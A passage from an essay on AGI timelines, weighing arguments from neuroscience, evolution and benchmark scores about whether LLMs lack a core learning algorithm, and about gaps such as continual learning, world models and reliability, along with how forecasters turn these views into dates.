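This rules out a brain whose details are all inborn. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and storing one bit about each would take about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. The genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and letting it learn, rather than a wiring diagram. Someone building an AGI would need only a substitute for those rules.

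But 775 megabytes is a lot of room for rules. At 40 characters a line, a program of that size would have more than 19 million lines. One reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that the genome could easily hold 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out. So the calculation doesn't help us choose between Byrnes's one core idea and Benson-Tilsen's several.

A short description can also be very hard to find. A password of 16 characters takes up 16 bytes, but guessing it could take a thief longer than the age of the universe. Evolution found the rules for the brain by testing variations on an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The calculation also doesn't limit how much compute the rules need, because a short program can run for a very long time. And genes work only inside a living cell and rely heavily on its chemistry, so an engineer without that chemistry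 might need a longer program.

LLMs have compact designs too. Another of Byrnes's critics thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of how they work. An LLM is large because of the numbers it learns in training, which correspond to the connections in an adult brain. The genome therefore supports the claim that a fairly compact learning algorithm can lead to human intelligence, but it isn't evidence that LLMs lack such an algorithm.

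### Is the cortex one circuit repeated?

Byrnes's claim about the cortex goes back at least to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that all of it performs the same basic operation. On this view, vision and hearing differ because different parts of the cortex receive different signals.

The best evidence comes from rerouting the signals. In the 1990s Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eyes fed the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use this region to see. Similarly, when people who have been blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, and they make more mistakes if researchers disrupt it with magnetic pulses.

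But the map of angles in the rerouted ferret cortex was less orderly than a normal one. Anatomy also differs from region to region. The motor cortex mostly lacks a distinct fourth layer, and in primates the main visual area has far more densely packed neurons than its neighbours. In mice with a mutation that stops sensory signals from reaching the cortex, genes still mark out the main regions before birth. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that the cortex may rely on many different elementary operations, which regions combine in different ways.

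A reasonable reading is that one flexible design covers the whole sheet and that evolution has tuned it for each region. No one knows how much the tuning matters, but each adjustment that intelligence needs is another thing for researchers to discover.

Crows and parrots solve some puzzles about as well as apes do, yet their brains have no six-layered cortex. If there is a single principle of intelligence, it doesn't depend on that anatomy. And if this level of intelligence evolved twice independently, the principle may be easier to find than the long failure to explain the cortex suggests.

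Even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't show that LLMs are missing anything. An LLM is mostly one kind of layer stacked dozens of times, with connections that start out random, and it too learns grammar, arithmetic and programming with the same circuit. Byrnes's argument depends on the cortex having a *different* learning algorithm from an LLM's, which uniformity can't establish.

### From chimpanzees to people

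The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, or roughly a quarter of a million generations. Byrnes points out that this gave evolution little time to do much. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. He takes this as a sign that human intelligence comes from something compact and very general. Researchers have at least three accounts of what changed, and AI developers would have something different to discover under each.

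The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, some 16 billion of them in the cortex, which is about what one would expect from a primate brain of that size. By her estimates, a chimpanzee has fewer than half as many in its cortex. If she's right that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, there may be no specifically human principle to find. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that even rats might have all the essential insights, and that the rest of brain evolution dealt with problems like blood supply and brain cancer. If so, an engineer who had copied the rat brain could scale it up by changing one number and buying more chips.

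This would explain why Byrnes expects the last stretch to be so quick. But it also supports the scaling view, because here more of the same produced new abilities. Neither argument is conclusive, since two brains can have the expected number of neurons and still connect them differently.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people give the individual brain too much credit. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years. The explorers had normal human brains but lacked the inherited knowledge of which plants to eat and how to make them safe. Henrich also draws on a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but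 far better at learning from someone else's demonstration.

If Henrich is right, rockets show what millions of people can do over thousands of years, and judging one brain's algorithm by them overestimates what it can do by itself. LLMs learn from what those people wrote down, so they may have some of the accumulated knowledge that mattered most. Byrnes could reply that the Nicaraguan children created a language without such an inheritance. But their language became richer as younger children learned it from older ones, so it is partly an example of what Henrich describes. Still, something in the brain must explain why chimpanzees never accumulated knowledge on this scale.

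Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli think they know roughly what it is. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), they argue that animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only people reason about the roles things play in a relation. A person can see that a founder is to her company as a parent is to a child, although a company looks nothing like a child. Many animals learn to tell "same" from "different", but Penn and his co-authors think the animals may be judging how varied a display looks. The three researchers find the same gap in how animals deal with hidden causes and with other minds. Many researchers who published replies disagreed and cited animals that seem to reason about relations.

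On this account, a copy of an ape's brain would lack at least one idea that we still have to discover. It resembles what Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs lack, the ability to pick up new analogies quickly and rework old concepts to fit them. Evolution added it in a short time, but to an ape that could already see, plan and climb trees. Engineers who start from somewhere else could take a long time to add it.

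### Why has nobody found it?

The obvious objection to the idea of an undiscovered principle of intelligence is that someone would already have found it. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on research, and whoever found a much more powerful way to build AI would make a fortune. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be fairly smooth.

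Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible, but some do. Suitcases got wheels surprisingly late, the "torpedo" baseball bat arrived only in 2025, and the original Bitcoin may have been possible years before someone made it. Elegant solutions can also take a long time to find. Mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. Byrnes considers the cortex his strongest reply, because it shows that there is a principle of intelligence to find.

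The suitcase and the bat are weak examples, because hardly anyone was looking for them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, but it suggests a much longer wait than Byrnes forecasts, because mathematicians have been working on it since 1859. His most useful example is the nuclear chain reaction, which physicists couldn't have produced much earlier because they didn't know enough about the nucleus. As he says, AI might depend on some missing piece of understanding in the same way. The chain reaction followed quickly once physicists had discovered fission, but before that very few people could have said how close it was.

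Byrnes's replies show that the principle could still be undiscovered, but not that it will be found soon. One of his readers notes that neuroscience is a fairly old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so anyone who gives up on LLMs has no compelling reason to expect a better approach within 5 or 10 years. Another reader offers cheaper computing as a reason. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, costs about $200,000. He expects that to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more people test ideas at the scale of a brain. Even so, he gives only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if current progress fizzles out.

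Someone may already have found the principle. A further reply to Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reply adds that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for LLMs, and that these match it but don't do much better. This suggests that design details matter less than scale. The simple core may already be in use, as a few standard operations, gradient descent and a great deal of data, and people may be overlooking it because it seems too dull. Byrnes would say that a system with the core could found companies by itself, but his critics can answer that an early or small version might not be able to.

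### Why the forecasts are decades apart

| | What is missing | How fast it could come | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2025 | One simple core | At any time, though probably not within 5 years | Probably 5–25 years |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | Several ideas, number unknown | Slowly, and partly in sequence | 3–10% within 10–15 years; median about 2075 |
| Demski, 2025 | Perhaps nothing bigger than recent changes to LLM training | Every few years, and faster with AI's help | About 50% by 2029 |

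In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm such forecasts require. He lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs as neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. An AI that differs from today's LLMs only in the last step or two could be close, while one that shares only the earliest steps could be much further off.

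His list also gives a rough rate for such steps, about one every 14 years from the 1950s to 2024 and about one every 5 years since 2010. Suppose ideas of the necessary size arrive every 10 years on average. If one is missing, the average wait is 10 years, which falls within Byrnes's range. If five are missing and they have to come in order, the average wait is 50 years. Counted from 2023, that ends in 2073, almost exactly Benson-Tilsen's median. At one idea every 5 years, the same five would take 25 years on average, which is at the far end of Byrnes's range.

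Neither of them calculated his forecast this way. Benson-Tilsen gives a 40–45% chance that human-level AI arrives in the roughly 45 years after the first 10 to 15, with a long tail after that, and warns that he more or less made the numbers up. But he says a proper model might start from the waiting times for several events in a row, which make a very early date unlikely.

Byrnes's reasons are looser. In support of a short timeline, he notes that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He also argues that developing his new kind of AI wouldn't require waiting for giant data centres or for companies to train a large pool of specialists. But the current state of research makes him sceptical of anything under 5 years, and he can't rule out more than 25. In mid-2026 he was still giving the same number of years, so the dates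 had moved a year later. This is reasonable if the discovery could come at any time, because one more year without it is weak evidence about when it will come.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't seem to have published a new median, but in the exchange with Demski he answered a narrower question. He gave a less than 4% chance that the work being done at OpenAI and similar companies leads to AGI by 2030. That leaves out AGI from anywhere else, so it doesn't replace his earlier forecast. He expects ideas to come slowly because, in his view, most researchers never have a big enough one, a lucky researcher has one, and an era-defining genius has several. He thinks giving everyone ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many.

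Demski doubts that the missing ideas are so rare. In his experience, a person can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of small improvements. AI researchers also get quick feedback, because they can try something, see whether it works, and try again if it doesn't. He points out that LLM developers changed their methods substantially in 2022 and again in 2024, when training on more text alone would have reached its limits. He also thinks Benson-Tilsen's argument from steel and bridges proves too much, because the fact that steel doesn't arrange itself into a bridge doesn't show that a bridge is a long way off when engineers are building one.

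He admits that his own view is unstable. His median forecast for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo, though both men are presumably describing the same LLMs.

The forecasts also depend on how long progress takes after the discovery. Byrnes adds at most about two years for this stage, but several of his readers think that is too short. They expect the first version of a new approach to be inefficient, so someone would run it on a huge cluster and automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new approach with LLMs, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Go programs took many years to improve from amateur to champion level, and one reader estimates that even AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times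 more compute to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best players.

Byrnes replies that an early version won't attract attention until it does something LLMs can't, and by then it will be nearly finished. That would leave people almost no warning. If his readers are right instead, it would take somewhat longer to arrive after the discovery, and people would have at least a year to watch it improve.

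## If the brain is a computer, which parts do today's machines lack?

If the wrong-architecture view is right, engineers should be able to build whatever the brain has that LLMs don't. People who hold this view usually name some or all of five gaps: continual learning, sample efficiency, world models, planning over many steps, and reliability. They agree much more on the list than on why the gaps exist or how long they will take to close.

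### Three explanations for one failure

Suppose an accountant tells a chatbot that her firm rounds every figure to the nearest thousand. A week later, in a new conversation, the chatbot gives her figures to the penny, whereas a new colleague would have remembered the rule.

Perhaps the network's structure is wrong. An LLM stores everything it has learned in the same huge set of connections, so adding a new fact tends to damage old ones. Or perhaps its training is wrong, because the network learned to predict text people had written, and nothing rewarded it for remembering a correction and acting on it later. Or the network may be fine and just need an extra component, such as a memory that holds what the accountant said.

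People often treat these explanations as one, but they imply different amounts of work. A company can add a memory to a model it already sells. If the structure is wrong, someone has to design a new kind of network and develop it to match LLMs, although the transformer replaced older designs within a few years. LeCun mostly blames the structure, while Richard Sutton, a founder of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, mostly blames the training. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) suggest that a memory module could keep adjusting an existing model to take in new experiences.

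### Learning on the job

People keep learning after they start work. According to one widely held theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new episode after a single experience, and the cortex absorbs its lasting lessons over days or weeks, partly during sleep. This lets us learn quickly without overwriting what we already know. An LLM in use can hold new information only in its *context*, the text it can take in at once. When the conversation ends, it loses that information unless other software saves it.

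The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this gap is decisive. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and leaves, and the teacher writes notes on what went wrong for the next student to read. However good the notes are, nobody learns to play. Patel thinks we teach LLMs a job in much the same way, whereas an employee improves by practising and noticing her own small mistakes.

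It is hard to train a model on what it encounters in use without making it forget what it already knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on old questions. When they adjusted all of its connections, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the few memory slots that the new facts used unusually heavily, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. However, they taught the model only facts, which are much easier to learn than a job.

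Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, consider continual learning the only gap between GPT-5 and AGI that requires a breakthrough. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others. They think the breakthrough needed is probably no larger than the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and much smaller than the arrival of LLMs trained on huge amounts of text.

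### Learning from little

A four-year-old has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), roughly a million times as much language. Ilya Sutskever regards this kind of gap as fundamental. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared an LLM to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks another student who also does well after practising for 100 hours would probably have the better career, because she has something that the extra practice doesn't supply.

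LeCun has a calculation that seems to show the opposite, that children take in a great deal of data. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported it in November 2026. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in her first four years, and her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

At 3 bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds both this total and the total for a four-year-old's visual input to 100 terabytes. So a four-year-old has seen about as much raw data as the largest LLMs have read, and LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

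Children who are blind from birth receive none of that visual data, yet they learn to talk, reason and do mathematics, which is a serious problem for this argument. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information, because each moment of vision looks almost exactly like the one before. The conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train their main models on images and sound as well.

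If LeCun's figures are right, the brain's advantage may have more to do with the kind of data it learns from than with how little it needs. A fair comparison also depends on whether we count evolution as part of the brain's training, since an LLM's training could be seen as a substitute for both evolution and childhood. Once trained, an LLM can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. Developers have largely relied on this ability instead of finding a way to train an LLM on as few words as a child hears. That may be enough for office work, where a company can train one model and run millions of copies, but it helps less in fields where nobody has much data.

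### Predicting the gist

LeCun's main complaint is that LLMs lack a world model. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language has turned out to be easy and the real world hard (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). A person about to knock a glass off a table can predict that it will smash. An LLM can too, because many people have written about broken glass, but LeCun doubts that text gives it a reliable grasp of physical situations nobody has described.

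Learning from video is difficult because so much of it is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a lawn, a program that predicts every pixel has to guess the position of each blade of grass. LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can leave the grass out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project on which LeCun worked at Meta, trained a video version as follows:

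1. The program cuts a video into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called an *encoder* turns the visible patches into lists of numbers that summarise what they show.
3. Another network, the *predictor*, uses these summaries to guess the summaries of the hidden patches.
4. A second copy of the encoder looks at the whole video and produces the summaries that the predictor was trying to guess.
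5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the guesses more accurate.

The encoder could give every video the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To discourage this, the researchers don't train the second copy directly, but set its connection strengths to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's.

After training on more than a million hours of video, the program could fill in missing parts of a scene, but it couldn't predict the effects of its own actions. So the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. They then gave the robot a photo of the result they wanted. The program generated hundreds of possible movements, predicted a summary of what the camera would show after each, and searched for the movement whose predicted summary was closest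 to the summary of the photo. After the robot made that movement, the program planned again from a new camera image.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two labs that weren't in the training videos, with ten trials per task in each lab. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model that learns by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10%, even after further training on the same collection of robot videos. In one lab, the researchers also tested Cosmos, which plans by generating video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded at either task.

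The researchers helped the robot, though, by supplying photos of two intermediate stages as well as the final result for each of these tasks. They also had to try several camera positions before one worked. Twenty trials per object isn't many, but the gap between 80% and 15% is too large to be luck.

The result supports LeCun's claim that predicting summaries takes less computation and works better for planning movements than predicting pixels. It is weaker evidence that LLMs have the wrong structure, because V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers. It differs from an LLM mainly in what it learns to predict, which is closer to a change in training than in structure. V-JEPA 2 also improved with more data and a bigger network, as LLMs do. When Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to an LLM, the combination answered questions about videos better than other models of its size on several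 tests. The system therefore fits all three explanations to some extent, and a company could add LeCun's idea to an LLM.

The idea has attracted large investment since V-JEPA 2. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He has been inconsistent about the limits of LLMs. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he says they won't lead to human-level intelligence. In June he told an audience in Paris that improving them could be one slow way to overcome their limitations.

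LeCun also accepts that LLMs are good at coding and mathematics, where one step follows fairly predictably from another. So his argument counts against an early date for AGI only if ordinary intellectual work requires a world model too. He and his supporters think it does, because a manager who wants to enter a new market has to predict the results of her actions, just as a robot does.

### Long plans and small errors

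People plan in layers. Someone travelling from New York to Paris decides to take a taxi to the airport long before deciding which hand will open the taxi door. An LLM can also write a layered plan, but *Transformer* describes even the best models as often unreliable on long tasks with many steps. It reports that advocates of world models attribute this to a poor understanding of cause and effect.

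LeCun's own approach hadn't solved this in 2025. Assran and colleagues explain that V-JEPA 2's predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the plan. That is why the robot needed photos of the intermediate stages. Danijar Hafner and colleagues got further in a video game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), they trained a program on recordings of people playing Minecraft and then let it practise inside its own world model. It was the first program to obtain diamonds without practising in the game itself. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the program succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

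LeCun also argues that LLMs will always struggle with long tasks because their mistakes accumulate. As Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* explains, an LLM produces text one token at a time, so each error affects what comes after it. If the chance of a fatal error at each step is *e*, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

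This argument is strong only if models can't recover from mistakes. A programmer's first draft is also full of errors, which she finds by running the program, and LLMs can do the same when a task provides such a check. The formula also implies that making errors ten times rarer allows tasks ten times as long. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on LLMs from accumulating errors, at least in software.

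Reliability outside software is less clear. People make things up too, but they usually have some sense of when they don't know. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that rewards a model for answering "I don't know". Anthropic's models gave false answers far less often, at close to the human rate. Khoja and Hiscott therefore expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem.

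Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, is less optimistic. He describes progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. A forecaster who watches only impressive demonstrations sees only the first nine of reliability and underestimates the work that remains. How many nines AGI needs depends on the job. Surgery needs more than headline writing, because a surgeon can't discard a bad incision the way an editor can discard a bad headline.

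### Learning from consequences, or from rules

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton traced the problem with LLMs to imitation. He argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen. A squirrel that misjudges a branch finds out at once, but an LLM that writes something false gets no such correction from the world and has no goal that the error would hinder.

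In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out *temporal difference learning*, a way to learn from changes in one's own expectations. Suppose a monkey expects three drops of juice and then hears a tone that usually means five. Its expectation rises by two drops, and it can use this difference to value whatever it did before the tone, without waiting for the juice. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells behave much as this algorithm predicts, so if the brain is a computer, this is one of the few parts of its programming that we can write down.

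In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton propose AI agents that would learn this way over months or years. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep and heart rate whether its advice was working. LLM developers can reply that they already use reinforcement learning. Since 2024 they have trained models by having them attempt huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct answers. This partly answers Sutton's objection, but the models still start from imitation and stop learning when their developers release them, so the rest of his objection is about continual learning.

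Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, thinks they need to be combined with *symbols*, the explicit variables and rules of ordinary computer programs. In the 1990s he gave the example of a network trained to output whatever binary number it receives, but shown only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, which ends in 1, the network typically gets the last digit wrong, because it never had to produce a 1 there during training. A person recognizes the rule "output equals input" and applies it to any number, and a one-line program can apply the same rule.

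LLMs are far more capable than the networks Marcus tested, but his proposal to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation has also done well, which makes it harder to tell who was right. An LLM can now multiply two long numbers by writing and running a short program, which manipulates symbols. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with software that checks each step of a proof. Marcus regards such systems as evidence for his view. A supporter of scaling can answer that engineers attached a symbolic tool to an LLM and didn't need a new architecture.

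They also disagree about how to interpret a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In early 2026 he said he would bet that there is another architecture to be found that is as big an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. But someone can expect a better architecture and still think the current one would reach AGI, only later or at greater cost.

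### The same list, different dates

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thinks AI agents can't yet do an employee's job because they lack continual learning, aren't good enough with images and sound, and struggle to use a computer as people do. He expects researchers to be able to solve these problems, and he bases his estimate of the time needed on about 15 years in the field.

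Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also says today's AI lacks continual learning, along with long-term planning and consistency. He points out that models that win medals in mathematics still make elementary mistakes. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

| Who | What they stress | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025 | Continual learning | Khoja: 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 |
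| Hassabis, January 2026 | Continual learning, planning, consistency | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job | Even odds by 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Several gaps, including continual learning | About 2035 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Generalisation | 5 to 20 years, for AI that learns as well as a person |
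| Sutton, 2015 | Learning from experience | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Marcus, December 2024 | Symbols and rules | A bet that AI won't manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 |
| LeCun, June 2026 | World models | Not in 2027 |

These people are not all forecasting the same thing. Khoja's figures are for a score above 95% on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, while LeCun rejected the idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre next year. Marcus's bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage includes tasks such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Most of the forecasts predate the models of 2026, and Sutton's is older than the transformer, so it can't reflect anything he has learned from LLMs.

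Even so, the table shows that the gap a forecaster stresses does little to determine the date they predict. Hassabis, Patel, Karpathy and Khoja all stress continual learning, but their dates run from 2028 to about 2035. Khoja and Marcus even co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. The forecasters differ in how large a discovery they think is necessary and how quickly they expect researchers to make it.

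### Ten abilities and one average

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. Each ability is worth 10 points. To test memory storage, for instance, an examiner might ask the model for the name of someone it met yesterday.

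| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points in about two and a half years. If that pace continued, a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, so keeping up that pace would require these abilities to start improving once the others reached their maximum scores.

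Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the published scores. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, when run in software that lets it work as an agent.

An average can hide a missing part. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Khoja's 95% threshold gives some protection. A model needs more than half marks in every ability to pass, because losing 5 points on one uses up the whole allowance.

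Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way of averaging instead. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, he calculates

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at −1 a single score near zero pulls the result down almost to zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

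The choice of formula strongly affects how close AGI appears and how fast it seems to be approaching. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90% on the ordinary average but only about 38% on Fourati's measure. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 60%, while its score on Fourati's measure would more than double, to about 54%.

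Fourati argues that his measure is more realistic because it matches results on other hard tests. But he compares GPT-5's score with results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and GPT-4's with a different test, so each match is based on a single model. A more fundamental problem is that the formula assumes every ability is vital and penalises any score close to zero, so it can't be used to test whether memory storage is vital. If a model can do the same work without its own long-term memory, the ordinary average is more accurate.

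The list of abilities has gaps too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it measures breadth across subjects but doesn't require a model to apply what it knows in unfamiliar conditions, and that it omits the ability to act independently. Planning is worth only 1 point in 100, and GPT-5 already gets that point. The sample task is to plan a 14-day itinerary through three European cities, which is much simpler than planning a company's next year. So a model could score 99% and still lack most of what LeCun and Patel think is missing.

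### Can other abilities make up for the missing ones?

Many people who hold the scaling view accept that LLMs lack some of the brain's parts but think they can do without them, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A model might use a long context in place of memory, written notes in place of experience, and more reinforcement learning in place of practice on the job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that models already learn within their context and that developers could train them to do this better, or even update their connections as they go. He thought several ideas close to existing ones might provide continual learning.

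Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a very long context is expensive, hard for a model to use well, and inadequate for tasks that require weeks of accumulated knowledge. A context of a million tokens, which several companies offered in 2025, holds about 750,000 words. If an office worker reads, hears and says 30,000 words a day, that is five working weeks. After six months, the worker would have nearly five times as much to draw on. A model would have to summarise that material to fit it in, and the summary may leave out details that matter months later.

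Notes don't have this limit, but Patel's saxophone students suggest another, which is that some skills are hard to put into words. The case of Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, supports both sides to some extent. He held conversations and scored above average on intelligence tests, so a mind can reason well without storing much that is new. But he couldn't live independently. He also got better over several days at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, although he didn't remember doing it before, so he was still learning in a way that an LLM with frozen connections can't.

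But an LLM has advantages that Molaison didn't. It can reread thousands of pages of notes in moments, and a company can regularly train a new version on what all the copies of the old one have done. No individual copy learns a skill by practicing it, but the next model might have that skill from the start. For common jobs, this could work better than human learning, because one round of training improves every copy.

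It is a worse fit for jobs that are rare or change quickly. In a December 2025 essay, Patel pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this would be a strange use of money if models would soon be able to learn on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AGI wasn't close. The companies could answer that the spending makes sense even if continual learning is a year away, since they want to sell useful models in the meantime. The training could also lead to continual learning, if practice in enough different skills teaches a model how to pick up new ones.

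The benchmarks in this dispute mostly measure what a model can do on its first day. A better test of substitution would give a model with notes and a person the same unfamiliar job for six months and compare how much each improves. If the model improved as much as the person, Patel would lose his main reason for forecasting a later date, even though the two would still be learning in different ways.

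## How does each view become a date?

A forecaster needs a rate to turn a view of the mind into a date. If she thinks the brain is a computer, she can estimate how much computing it does and when developers will be able to afford that much. If she thinks an idea is missing, she has to guess how often people come up with ideas of that size. If she isn't sure which view is right, she has to average over several, which can give odd results.

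### How much computing a brain does

A *biological anchor* is an estimate of the compute AGI needs, taken from the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. The best-known recent version starts with work that Joseph Carlsmith did for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, put most weight on a calculation about signals between neurons:

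1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Working out the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations.
4. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s should be enough to do what the brain does.

He expects the same computing power to cover both learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures leave out most of the chemistry inside a neuron, because it can affect thinking only by changing the signals the neuron sends. To defend his figure of 10²⁶, Hameroff would have to show that this chemistry can't be left out.

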